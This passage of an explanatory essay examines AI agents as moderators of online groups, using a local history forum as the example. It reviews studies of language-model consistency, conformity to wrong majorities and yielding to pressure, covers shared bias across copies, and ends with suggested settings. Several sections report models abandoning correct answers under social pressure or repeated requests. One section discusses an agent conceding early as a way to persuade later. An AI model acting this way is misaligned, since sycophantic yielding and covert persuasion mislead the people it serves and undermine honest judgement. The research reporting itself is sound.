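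Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithms, so that their judgements closely matched the software's. If the history group's volunteer followed software like this, her removals would still appear under her name. Members would think a neighbour had read their posts and decided for herself, so any doubts they had about AI moderation would not come up. The machine's influence would be hidden from them even if the volunteer knew how much she relied on it.

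### What ratings can and can't measure

Surveys are a good way to study whether people see a moderator as legitimate. If members say they trust it and accept its right to remove posts, that is direct evidence, as long as they answer honestly.

The pressure that comes from a moderator's steadiness is harder to measure, because it is the difference between what a member does under a steady moderator and what she would have done under an unsteady one. She has experienced only one of the two, so she can report how pressured she felt but can only guess at the difference. Feelings and behaviour can also diverge. In Chen and colleagues' shape game, the people who agreed least with their group's description still matched it.

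In the Twitter survey, Katsaros and colleagues modelled perceived fairness and reoffending using how often people had broken rules before, whether they agreed with the decision, and their answers about how Twitter had handled their case. These predictors explained 64 per cent of the variation in perceived fairness but only 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the fairness ratings came from the same questionnaire as most of the predictors, whereas reoffending also depends on how much people post and whether Twitter catches them. Still, the gap means that a moderator's fairness ratings are a poor guide to how much the moderator changes behaviour.

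Surveys also miss people who have left. Katsaros and colleagues could invite only people who still used Twitter, and 5.6 per cent of those who saw the invitation started the survey. In the history group, if the members who most dislike the software's limits leave in the first year, the software's average rating will rise even if nobody who stays has changed their mind. An experiment comparing steady and unsteady moderators would therefore have to track everyone, including those who stop posting.

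## Tests of how consistent AI agents really are

People who worry about AI moderators assume the moderators are consistent. Since 2025, researchers have tested much of this assumption, mostly by giving language models the same case several times, changing details that shouldn't matter, or showing them what others had answered. Few of the tests involved moderation, and the results vary greatly with the kind of consistency tested.

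### Repeated and reworded cases

The simplest test of consistency is to ask a model to judge the same thing again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models repeatedly compared the same pairs of answers to questions and chose the better one. Each reversed its verdict about 14 per cent of the time, but the rate varied a lot between questions. Both models exceeded 20 per cent on eight of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 56 per cent on one.

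A model can also give consistent verdicts when a question is repeated but change them when an irrelevant detail changes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of paired answers on two sets of questions. It measured agreement between repeat runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Every model scored between 0.84 and 0.99. But some verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, although their order makes no difference to which is better. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest alpha on both sets, yet the swap changed 19 per cent of its verdicts on one set and 37 per cent on the other. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 4 and 2 per cent.

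*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stay correct when a question is repeated and when it is changed slightly. The researchers wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models each answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, but on average they would get all 16 right on only 86 per cent of the sets.

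For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, hardly any of that drop came from inconsistent answers to the same question. It was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have got 16 in a row right about 70 per cent of the time (0.978^16). It actually did so 92.4 per cent of the time, because the mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. On a given question, it had a 97.9 per cent chance of being right at least once in four tries and a 97.5 per cent chance of being right all four times. Changing a question slightly affected whether it was right more than asking the same question again did. In the history group, a moderator like this might always remove one post about the railway and always keep a nearly identical one.

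Weaker models were less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on 69 per cent of single tries but got all 16 right on only 19 per cent of the sets. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 also fell, from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent, when it ran at low reasoning effort. A platform that checks millions of posts has an obvious reason to use a small model and keep its reasoning short, so the AI moderators people actually encounter may be less consistent than the best models were in these tests.

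The test is harsher than ordinary use in other ways. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and more than half of those questions include a picture. On the sets without pictures, the nine best models got all 16 right 83 to 97 per cent of the time.

An AI agent's overall results can also stay steady while its individual decisions change. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 tried five times to identify who or what had written each of 1,240 Reddit comments. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1 per cent, but it gave the same answer all five times for only 32.6 per cent of the comments. This was a hard guessing task, and keeping or removing a post leaves much less room for variety. But a volunteer who checked only that the history group's software removed about 30 posts a week could still miss inconsistent decisions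 about which posts to remove.

A supplier can also change a group's moderator by replacing the model it runs on. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could run their final tests. If the history group had used the older model, its moderator would have changed without the group deciding to change it.

### Machines and people judging the same posts

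Human moderators disagree too, and on ordinary rudeness they seem to disagree with one another about as much as with language models. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, took 520 posts that the social network Bluesky's official moderators had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label. Two of the researchers and seven language models judged all the posts using Bluesky's definition of rudeness. The models agreed with the official moderators on 84 to 91 per cent of the posts, and the human judges agreed with one another on 83 to 92 per cent.

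These figures are well above chance. If two moderators each flagged 40 per cent of the posts at random, they would agree on 52 per cent. Still, changing the moderator would change roughly one decision in ten, whether the new one was a person or a model. The study didn't measure how consistent any one moderator was, because none judged the same posts twice, and the researchers turned off the models' randomness where they could.

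People and AI systems also disagree about which online comments to remove. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content* describes a study by Aviv Barnoy that used real comments handled by OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections. Barnoy compared the first decision of OpenWeb's AI-assisted system, the final decision of its professional moderators, and 8,588 decisions by 863 registered users. Users would have kept about two-thirds of the comments. Their decisions were considerably closer to the AI's than to those of the professionals, who were stricter overall. The AI and the professionals disagreed most in certain categories, especially hate speech.

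The comparison isn't quite even, because the AI chose between publishing a comment and holding it, while the professionals chose between publishing and blocking. It also measures strictness rather than consistency. But it weakens the assumption that a machine must be the stricter enforcer. If the history group's software let through more than the volunteer did, members might stray further off topic under the software, even if it applied its own standard consistently.

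Language models also had trouble judging hate speech in Chance and Chang (2026). *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight language-model systems, four of them built for moderation, on slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves with pride or affection. Each of the 300 posts contained one of three slurs and had been judged by at least five people from the relevant community. The systems' agreement with those people was measured with Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30.

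One of the systems, WildGuard, flagged every post that used a slur in its reclaimed sense, along with nearly all the hostile ones. This made it almost perfectly consistent but useless for telling the two apart, though its makers had designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. The systems also served some communities worse than others. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black communities, where nearly every score was below zero. A ban on hate speech that applies to everyone can therefore silence one group's friendly talk more than another's.

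Chance and Chang found that the decision on a post depended a good deal on which company's system the platform used. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), by contrast, reports that Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 mostly made the same decisions on moderated posts in general. The two findings are compatible, because Chance and Chang chose posts whose meaning depends on who is speaking and tested older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Newer models may well agree on most posts and still disagree on the ones that members argue about.

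The second study also found that neither model ever cited 36.7 per cent of the rules in the written policy. Perhaps nobody had broken those rules, or perhaps the models cited the same few rules for most removals. In the latter case, members who learned the rules from removal notices would learn only part of the group's policy.

### Agents that give in

Many language models are easily swayed. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave models that can read images a version of Asch's line task and similar tasks with colours and dots. The models answered correctly on their own. The researchers then added a list of wrong answers, supposedly from other participants, and measured how likely the models were to give the wrong answer too.

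That probability rose with the number of wrong answers. For most models it kept rising up to ten wrong answers, and some sided with the group almost every time. A few large models levelled off at three or four, as Asch's subjects had. In tests on one model, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and almost disappeared when half were. Harder tasks increased conformity, as did telling the model that the others were scientists, judges or members of its own group. Telling it that they were children or chatbots reduced conformity.

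Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, studied shared identity more closely. They gave 12 models questions from nine sets, ranging from line judgements to logic puzzles, and showed them the same wrong answer from seven others. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 per cent of the time. In other versions, the researchers told each model that it belonged to the same group as the majority or to a different one. The groups were AI and human, different model families, or "Blue" and "Green". Some versions added an ally who gave the correct answer.

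| Who gave the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Asch's subjects made far fewer errors when they had an ally. The models hardly reacted to an ally from the majority's group, and they conformed more when an outsider contradicted their own group. This seems to conflict with Bellina and colleagues' result, but their participants had no group labels, and dissent made up a fifth of the answers, a larger share than one ally against seven. A model may go by the number of answers when it has no information about who gave them, and give more weight to group membership when the groups are labeled.

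In the history group, most of those contradicting an AI agent would be human. Models followed a wrong human majority 11.8 per cent of the time and a wrong AI majority 17.4 per cent, so an agent might give way a little more readily to other agents than to the human members. When Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7 per cent and most of the effects of identity disappeared. The models still conformed sometimes, but much less than the people Asch studied.

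Some of the changes that look like yielding to other agents happen only because a model's answers are unstable. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions. On the questions where the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each copy to reconsider without telling it what the others had said, and 37 per cent of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3 per cent (960) changed to another copy's answer once the model could see it. Of these changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

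The model was already unsure about these questions, and how often it changed its answer depended heavily on which model it was. On the same set of exam questions, reconsideration alone changed 12 per cent of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. If the history group's moderator behaved like Qwen3-Plus, a member could win many appeals just by asking again, whatever reasons she gave.

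Models can also yield partially. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) put four models under pressure to abandon their answers. Depending on the model and the kind of comparison, they yielded somewhat in 21 to 68 per cent of cases but completely in only 1 to 18 per cent. Whether they held firm also depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

An agent that never changes its position, as in the averaging model, is therefore a poor description of these systems. But even when the agent in that model yielded a little, it still drew the group members most of the way to its position. Its influence depends on whether it yields less than they do, and none of these experiments measured how much the agent and the group members each yielded in the same conversation.

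An operator can also set up the software so that a model that would normally give in to pressure doesn't. If the history group's software judges each post in a fresh conversation, the forty complaints about its last decision aren't in the model's input, so they can't affect how it judges the next post.

### Tired people and long conversations

People often prefer a machine moderator because human moderators get tired and have moods. The studies of human disagreement don't test these effects, because Chou and colleagues and Barnoy compared different judges with one another, not the same judge at the start and end of a shift. People also make mistakes when they are under little strain. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people worked at their own pace and took about a minute over each question, yet they got 9 per cent of the final questions wrong, and a reviewer attributed every mistake to the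 person rather than the question.

Fatigue or irritation plausibly makes this worse, but measuring the effect would require slipping the same posts into a moderator's queue early and late in the day, and again after an argument with a member. The test would also give a human figure to compare with the 14 per cent of verdicts that the two language models reversed. Without that figure, nobody can say how much consistency a group gains by replacing a tired volunteer with a language model.

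A language model doesn't tire, but a long conversation can affect it in a way that looks similar, because each reply depends on everything in the conversation so far. After two hours of arguing with an angry member, the model is responding to a very different text from the one it started with, and its tone or stated character could shift. Researchers call this persona drift. The tests described here can't detect it, because they used single questions or a round or two of reconsideration. A proper test would compare the model's replies to the same complaint from the same member in the third message and the three-hundredth.

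AI agents may be even-tempered in some situations and not in others. Foote and colleagues' chatbots stayed calm when Reddit users insulted them. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is also true of other models, an agent trained to be courteous in customer support may be less courteous in a quarrel about a town's railway.

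Tone also varies between companies. Kelly and colleagues examined wrong answers and found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. A language model labelled the answers, so the figures are approximate, but the gap remained when a second model repeated the labelling.

The wording of explanations stays the most constant. In Chance and Chang's audit, the five systems that gave reasons used nearly the same words each time they judged a post, and three of them repeated themselves almost exactly. The explanations were also similar across systems, even where the verdicts differed. Members who read only the explanations could easily conclude that the moderators agreed more than they did.

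### The same lean in many groups

Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers it learned in training. For any post, the weights determine how probable each possible answer is, and the software then picks one, often with some randomness. Two copies given the same post and instructions may therefore answer differently, but they have the same probabilities and so the same biases.

Hao and colleagues' five copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, even with the setting for randomness at zero, but they also shared many mistakes. A single copy was right 75.1 per cent of the time, and taking a majority vote of all five raised that only to 76.2 per cent. If the copies had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The paper's figures imply that all five gave the same wrong answer on more than 500 of the 4,900 questions. Five people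 would share some mistakes too, since some questions are hard for everyone.

Rewording a prompt doesn't add much variety either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 answers from each of 42 models to 30 prompts and four paraphrases of each. On average, a model's answers to a prompt had a similarity of 0.82 when the wording was the same and 0.78 when it differed. This similarity gave the agents in Chen and colleagues' shape game a shared vocabulary from the start.

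This matters more as one moderator covers more groups. Suppose 400 history groups each get 100 borderline posts a month, of which 20 should be removed. In one case, a single model moderates every group and removes each borderline post with a probability of 23 per cent. In the other, each group has its own volunteer moderator, and the volunteers' removal rates average the correct 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

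| | One group (100 posts) | All groups (40,000 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra removals from the model's bias | 3 | 1,200 |
| Random variation in the model's removals | about 4 | about 84 |
| Typical error of the volunteers, in either direction | about 11 | about 215 |

The bias grows in proportion to the number of groups, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so 400 times as many posts means only 20 times as much variation. Within one group, the software moderates better than the volunteers, and a month's removals are too few to reveal its bias. Across all the groups, its error is more than five times that of the volunteers, whose strict and lenient decisions largely cancel out.

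The example favors the volunteers by assuming that they have no bias in common. People who grew up in the same country or read the same moderators' handbook will share some biases. Using several companies' models might also help less than one would hope. On one set of Kelly and colleagues' questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while models had little trouble with the other three. But the researchers deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong, so shared failures are probably rarer in ordinary posts.

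Current agents are therefore most clearly consistent across copies. The best models also give steady answers when a clear case is repeated in the same form, but are much less steady when the wording changes or the case is disputed. They yield to objections too often to count as immovable, unless the operator keeps objections from reaching them. Whether they stay even-tempered in long conversations is largely unmeasured. Asch and Moscovici each studied pressure within a single group, so their experiments provide little evidence about the effect of a slight bias repeated across four hundred groups.

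## Design choices for agents that take part in groups

The company that makes a model sets the weights that every copy shares, but whoever runs an agent in a group decides how firmly it holds a rule, how many agents take part and who can overrule them. Hardly anyone has tested these choices on groups of people, so most of the evidence for them comes from related research.

### Steady rules that members can change

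A consistent moderator can still change a rule for everybody when enough members object. The rule stays predictable enough to learn easily, and the group controls what it is. In a study by Wang and colleagues, job seekers valued being able to appeal regardless of how often the system made mistakes, which suggests that people want a way to object even to a good moderator. But this support is indirect, because no known experiment compares a moderator that revises its rules with one that doesn't.

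One drawback is that the agent may give in to a member who keeps objecting. Some models change most of their answers when someone just asks them to reconsider. The decision to revise a rule should therefore depend on how many different members object, or on a vote, not on a single conversation with the agent.

Another drawback is that the group may not notice the revision. Under the stricter moderator in the rule-learning example, each surviving parking post divides the odds of a rule by 47.5. A member who puts those odds at 99 to 1 should lower them to about 2 to 1 after seeing one such post stay up. After a second, the odds are about 23 to 1 against a rule. Under the laxer moderator, it takes nine surviving posts to reach odds that low. Steady enforcement therefore makes the end of a rule easy to recognise, but only if someone posts about parking. Members who are sure of the rule won't,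 so a steady moderator has to announce the change.

An agent that joins a group as an ordinary member could pick up the group's habits early and keep its behavior steady later, as people tended to do in Chen and colleagues' shape game. The other members would then have stable behavior to match that they had partly shaped themselves.

How much of the group's final position would be the members' own depends on how fast the agent adapts. In the averaging model, the members start at 20, the agent starts at 80, and the members move 5 per cent of the gap each round. If the agent also moves 5 per cent for ten rounds and then stops, the members all end up where it stopped, at about 60. If it had kept moving, they would have met at 50. So an agent that adapts no faster than the members still pulls them most of the way to its starting position. If it moves 20 per cent of the gap for those ten rounds,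 it stops at about 35, and the members end up there instead.

Support for this choice is weak, because Chen's agents followed the same instructions for the whole game and nobody tested agents that switched partway through. Early concessions may also earn less goodwill for a machine than for a person, since Mahmoodi and colleagues' participants rewarded a human partner for listening but not a computer. An operator who has an agent concede early so that it can win more later is also using concession as a persuasion technique. That seems harmless when a group is choosing between "c. 1920" and "1920s", where any shared answer will do, but harder to defend when the question is a matter of opinion.

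### How many agents, and how different

Limiting the share of agents in a group should stop them from dominating it through their numbers. The shape game provides some support for this, since agents clearly had more influence than people only in groups with eight or more agents. But the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention varied so much between models and networks that no single limit is clearly safe.

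A limit on accounts can also miss how much the agents write. If agents make up a share a of the accounts and each posts r times as often as the average person, then

agents' share of messages = ar / (ar + 1 − a)

Twenty agents in a group of 200 are 10 per cent of the accounts, but if each posts ten times as often as a person, they write 53 per cent of the messages. A single agent posting at that rate in a group of the same size writes 4.8 per cent. Limiting messages makes more sense than limiting accounts, although some members will wait longer for help.

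If a group does want several agents, running them on different models should make it less likely that they all lean the same way. Suppose k equally accurate agents make errors with an average correlation of ρ. Averaging their judgements is then only as good as averaging those of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Five agents with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 1.9. Those correlations are only illustrations, and models from different companies share mistakes too, so the gain could be small. Whether people would conform less to a mixed set of agents is also unknown.

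Giving copies of one model different names and personalities is easier, but it could make the problem worse. A persona probably changes an agent's style more than its judgement, so five personas could make one repeated opinion look like five separate ones. Weaver and colleagues' first experiment suggests that this would give the opinion more weight. Operators who use personas should at least tell group members which agents run on the same model.

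Mixing models can also make moderation unfair. If two models share the queue and disagree about one borderline post in ten, some posts will stay up only because of which model read them. Using one model within each group and different models in different groups would be fairer.

One good experiment supports deliberate randomness. In the colouring game, bots that made a few random moves helped groups get out of dead ends. A tool that suggests identifications for old photographs could work in the same way, because an unlikely suggestion may start a useful search and takes up only a minute of members' time. Randomness would be unfair in sanctions. If the software randomly spared one violation in ten, two members who wrote the same forbidden post would get different treatment 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Someone who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least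 one post through.

An operator who wants some randomness in moderation can randomize which decisions get checked instead of the decisions themselves. If a volunteer reviews a random tenth of the removals, every removed post has the same chance of a second look, and the group learns roughly how often the software removes posts by mistake.

### An agent that disagrees

Asch's subjects made far fewer errors when one other person broke the majority's unanimity. *Advocatus DiaBOTli* (Ballot, 2024), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested whether an AI agent can have the same effect. In a preregistered online experiment, 94 people faced a majority of confederates, and a software agent either sided with the majority or dissented. People conformed less when the agent dissented, a medium-sized effect. The effect did not depend on their attitude to AI or on whether the task was social or analytical,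 though a sample of 94 could easily miss modest differences between these conditions or attitudes.

The agent's dissent also improved accuracy more on social tasks than on analytical ones. Ballot suggests that an agent can weaken a majority's influence on any kind of task, but that its ability to persuade people of its own answer may depend on the task. If so, a dissenting agent could reduce the majority's influence over members without simply taking over that influence itself, which is what a designer would want.

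Because Ballot compared the dissenter with an agent that joined the majority, some of the difference could come from the extra voice on the majority's side. Asch's results make that less likely, because adding people to a majority of three had little effect. The result also fits earlier experiments cited in the thesis, where dissenting robots reduced conformity. Still, this is one small study of short tasks, and members of a real group would get to know an agent that always disagreed. An agent that objects only when it can cite a date, a map or a document will dissent less often, but it should seem less stubborn than Lee and Lee's dissenter did when it objected vaguely.

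### Labels and appeals to a person

Members who know that a machine wrote a notice can decide how much weight to give it. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Claude should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even if an operator has given it another name. But a member who assumes that a volunteer wrote the notice has no reason to ask, so an AI moderator needs a permanent label.

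The reason to label AI agents is more to be honest with people than to protect them from influence, because machines have often kept their influence even when labelled. The drawbacks seem small. People may trust a labelled AI moderator less on ambiguous posts, but that could be the right response. A label can't show the combined effect of hundreds of removals, so the operator could also publish a monthly count of removals by subject.

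Appeals have better support, at least as something people want. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes a common arrangement where software handles the cases it scores with high confidence, people handle the uncertain ones, and people can overrule the software. This isn't enough, because even the best models can be reliably wrong about a particular case. Members therefore need to be able to start an appeal themselves, even against a decision the software scored as certain.

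Appeals use up some of the volunteer time that the software saves. Commercial moderators in research cited by Barnoy hoped that machines would take over the repetitive "cleaning" and leave them free to look after the culture of the discussion. Appeals can also bring back the volunteer's inconsistency, and they help only those who complain. A group can limit both problems by treating a successful appeal as a precedent. If the volunteer restores one post about railway timetables, the software should then allow all similar posts.

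A human reviewer won't necessarily be more lenient than the AI, since the professional moderators in Barnoy's comparison were stricter. In Li and colleagues' experiment, suggested verdicts changed how people judged disputes, so to stay independent, a volunteer reviewer should read the post and form a view before seeing the software's reason for removing it.

### Should enforcement have gaps?

All of these choices assume that a moderator should apply its current rule every time. Legal scholars disputed that before language models could moderate a forum. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), Jonathan Zittrain warned about "perfect enforcement", meaning technology that prevents every violation or catches every violator. Many rules are tolerable partly because nobody applies them to every case. When enforcement is incomplete, people can do harmless things that a rule forbids, and everyone else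 can find out whether they mind. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argued that people who automate enforcement should preserve some of its inefficiency.

Supporters of equal treatment can fairly reply that human lapses don't benefit everyone equally. In *Discretionless Policing* (2007), Elizabeth Joh argued that automated traffic enforcement could curb pretextual stops. In these stops, which raise concerns about racial bias, police use a minor traffic offence as an excuse to investigate someone. The history group's volunteer may likewise overlook a founder's parking post more readily than a newcomer's. Supporters would add that the group should repeal a bad rule for everyone instead of relying on the volunteer to miss violations.

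Critics can reply that automation moves discretion to the programmer rather than removing it. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed data from a car's hour-long commute and asked each to write software that issued tickets. Although everyone had the same data and speed limits, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Each program was perfectly consistent, but the driver's punishment depended on who had written it. Supporters of automation could accept this and point out that, unlike a volunteer's mood, a programmer's choice is written down where others can inspect and correct it.

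The critics' best point is that breaches of a norm can help a group decide whether to change it. Members can vote on a parking rule at any time, but after two years without a parking post they may not know what they are missing. If a post slips through and starts a good conversation, they get evidence they couldn't get from debating the rule. Barnoy cites a similar warning that removing all incivility ignores the useful role heated or norm-challenging speech can play.

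A group can get much of this benefit without treating anyone unequally. The history group could borrow the idea of "Promo Friday" and allow any subject on one day each month. Everyone would have the same chance to break the usual rule, and members could see the results. A fair objection is that planned exceptions test only the rules somebody thought to suspend, whereas accidental lapses test all of them. But a lapse by a volunteer who favours her friends is also a poor test, because members mostly see what her friends want to post.

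Judgement and consistency also conflict less than the dispute suggests. Barnoy lists "consistency versus contextual discretion" among the trade-offs of moderation, but cites research in which people labelled hate speech more consistently when they could see the surrounding conversation. Context helps a moderator work out which cases are alike, something a simple word filter can't do.

### What developers' documents ask for

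Anthropic's constitution for Claude raises two concerns about uniformity across copies. The first is that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution therefore asks Claude to help people reason for themselves and to avoid "a homogenization of views". The second is that Claude's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations".

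Their remedies include offering balanced perspectives and, by default, not sharing personal opinions on contested political topics. That suits an assistant that answers questions, but a moderator can't stay neutral in the same way, because leaving a post up is also a decision.

The constitution asks for stable character and values, but lets tone vary with the setting. It generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and says that this makes behaviour less predictable. It requires Claude to hold firm against any argument, however persuasive, mainly in a short list of extreme cases, such as requests to help make weapons capable of mass casualties. Rules about parking posts are much less serious than the cases on that list, so a moderator built on Claude should be open to a good objection. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and may not fully fit specialised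 ones.

Askell and Carlsmith also treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing its influence, or if people would be upset to learn of it. An operator could apply this test to a group by asking how members would react to a list of the subjects they no longer raise. But the test is for attempts to influence someone, and a steady moderator could narrow a group's discussions without anybody attempting to.

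OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". The revision adds defaults on supporting people's agency and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that it also drops most of the rules about style. An agent that follows each group's norms should behave less uniformly across groups, but within a group it would reinforce whatever norm already prevails.

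Operators can change some of this. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already separated fixed rules from defaults that users or developers could override. Two groups using the same model may therefore get different moderators if somebody in each group changes the settings.

In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027. Human control matters for appeals against an AI moderator's decisions and for switching off a faulty moderator. It helps less against gradual influence on a group, because a moderator can obey its operator completely and still narrow what members discuss.

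These documents describe aims, and models do not always meet them. OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with its Spec 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent, on its own measure, which includes tone. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published specifications and found that Anthropic's models followed theirs most closely. In its main comparison, a model from the same company judged each model's answers, so the audit could miss any misreading of the specification that both models shared.

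### Settings for a forum of 200 members

Suppose the history group has 200 members, one volunteer and about 30 removals a week. These settings would keep the software consistent while letting the members change what it enforces.

| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revising rules | Ten members can call a vote, and any change applies to everyone from an announced date | One persistent member can't wear the software down |
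| Adapting, then holding firm | The agent copies the group's photo labels for a month, then keeps to them | The convention comes mostly from members and then stays stable |
| Share of agents | One agent, which writes at most 5 per cent of messages | Agents can't look like a majority |
| Variety of models | One model makes all removals, and a model from another company rechecks a sample | Members face one standard, and disagreements may reveal a bias |
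| Random variation | None in removals, some in suggestions about photographs | Like posts get like treatment, but searches stay varied |
| Dissent | Only about photographs, and only with a source | The agent can break a false consensus without taking sides in arguments about opinions |
| Disclosure | An "AI moderator" label on every notice and a monthly count of removals by subject | Members can see who acted and what the removals add up to |
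| Appeal | The volunteer reads the post before the software's reason, and successful appeals set precedents | The review is independent, and people who didn't complain benefit too |

The numbers are starting points. Ten members are 5 per cent of the group, but if only 40 people post regularly, ten is a quarter of the active members, and a lower figure might work better. If members appeal against one removal in ten, the volunteer has about three appeals a week. Re-examining a random tenth of the removals adds another three, and the total is still far less work than reading every post.

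The dissent setting is cautious because this agent can also delete posts. Members might hesitate to argue with it about the corn exchange if they think it will judge their next post, so its notices should say that disagreeing with it about a photograph is never a reason for removal. A group that wanted a more active dissenter could give that role to a separate agent that cannot remove anything.

The group could also hold its open day on the first Sunday of each month. If posts about parking regularly lead to good conversations on those days, members will have a reason to call a vote, one that the removal records could not have provided.
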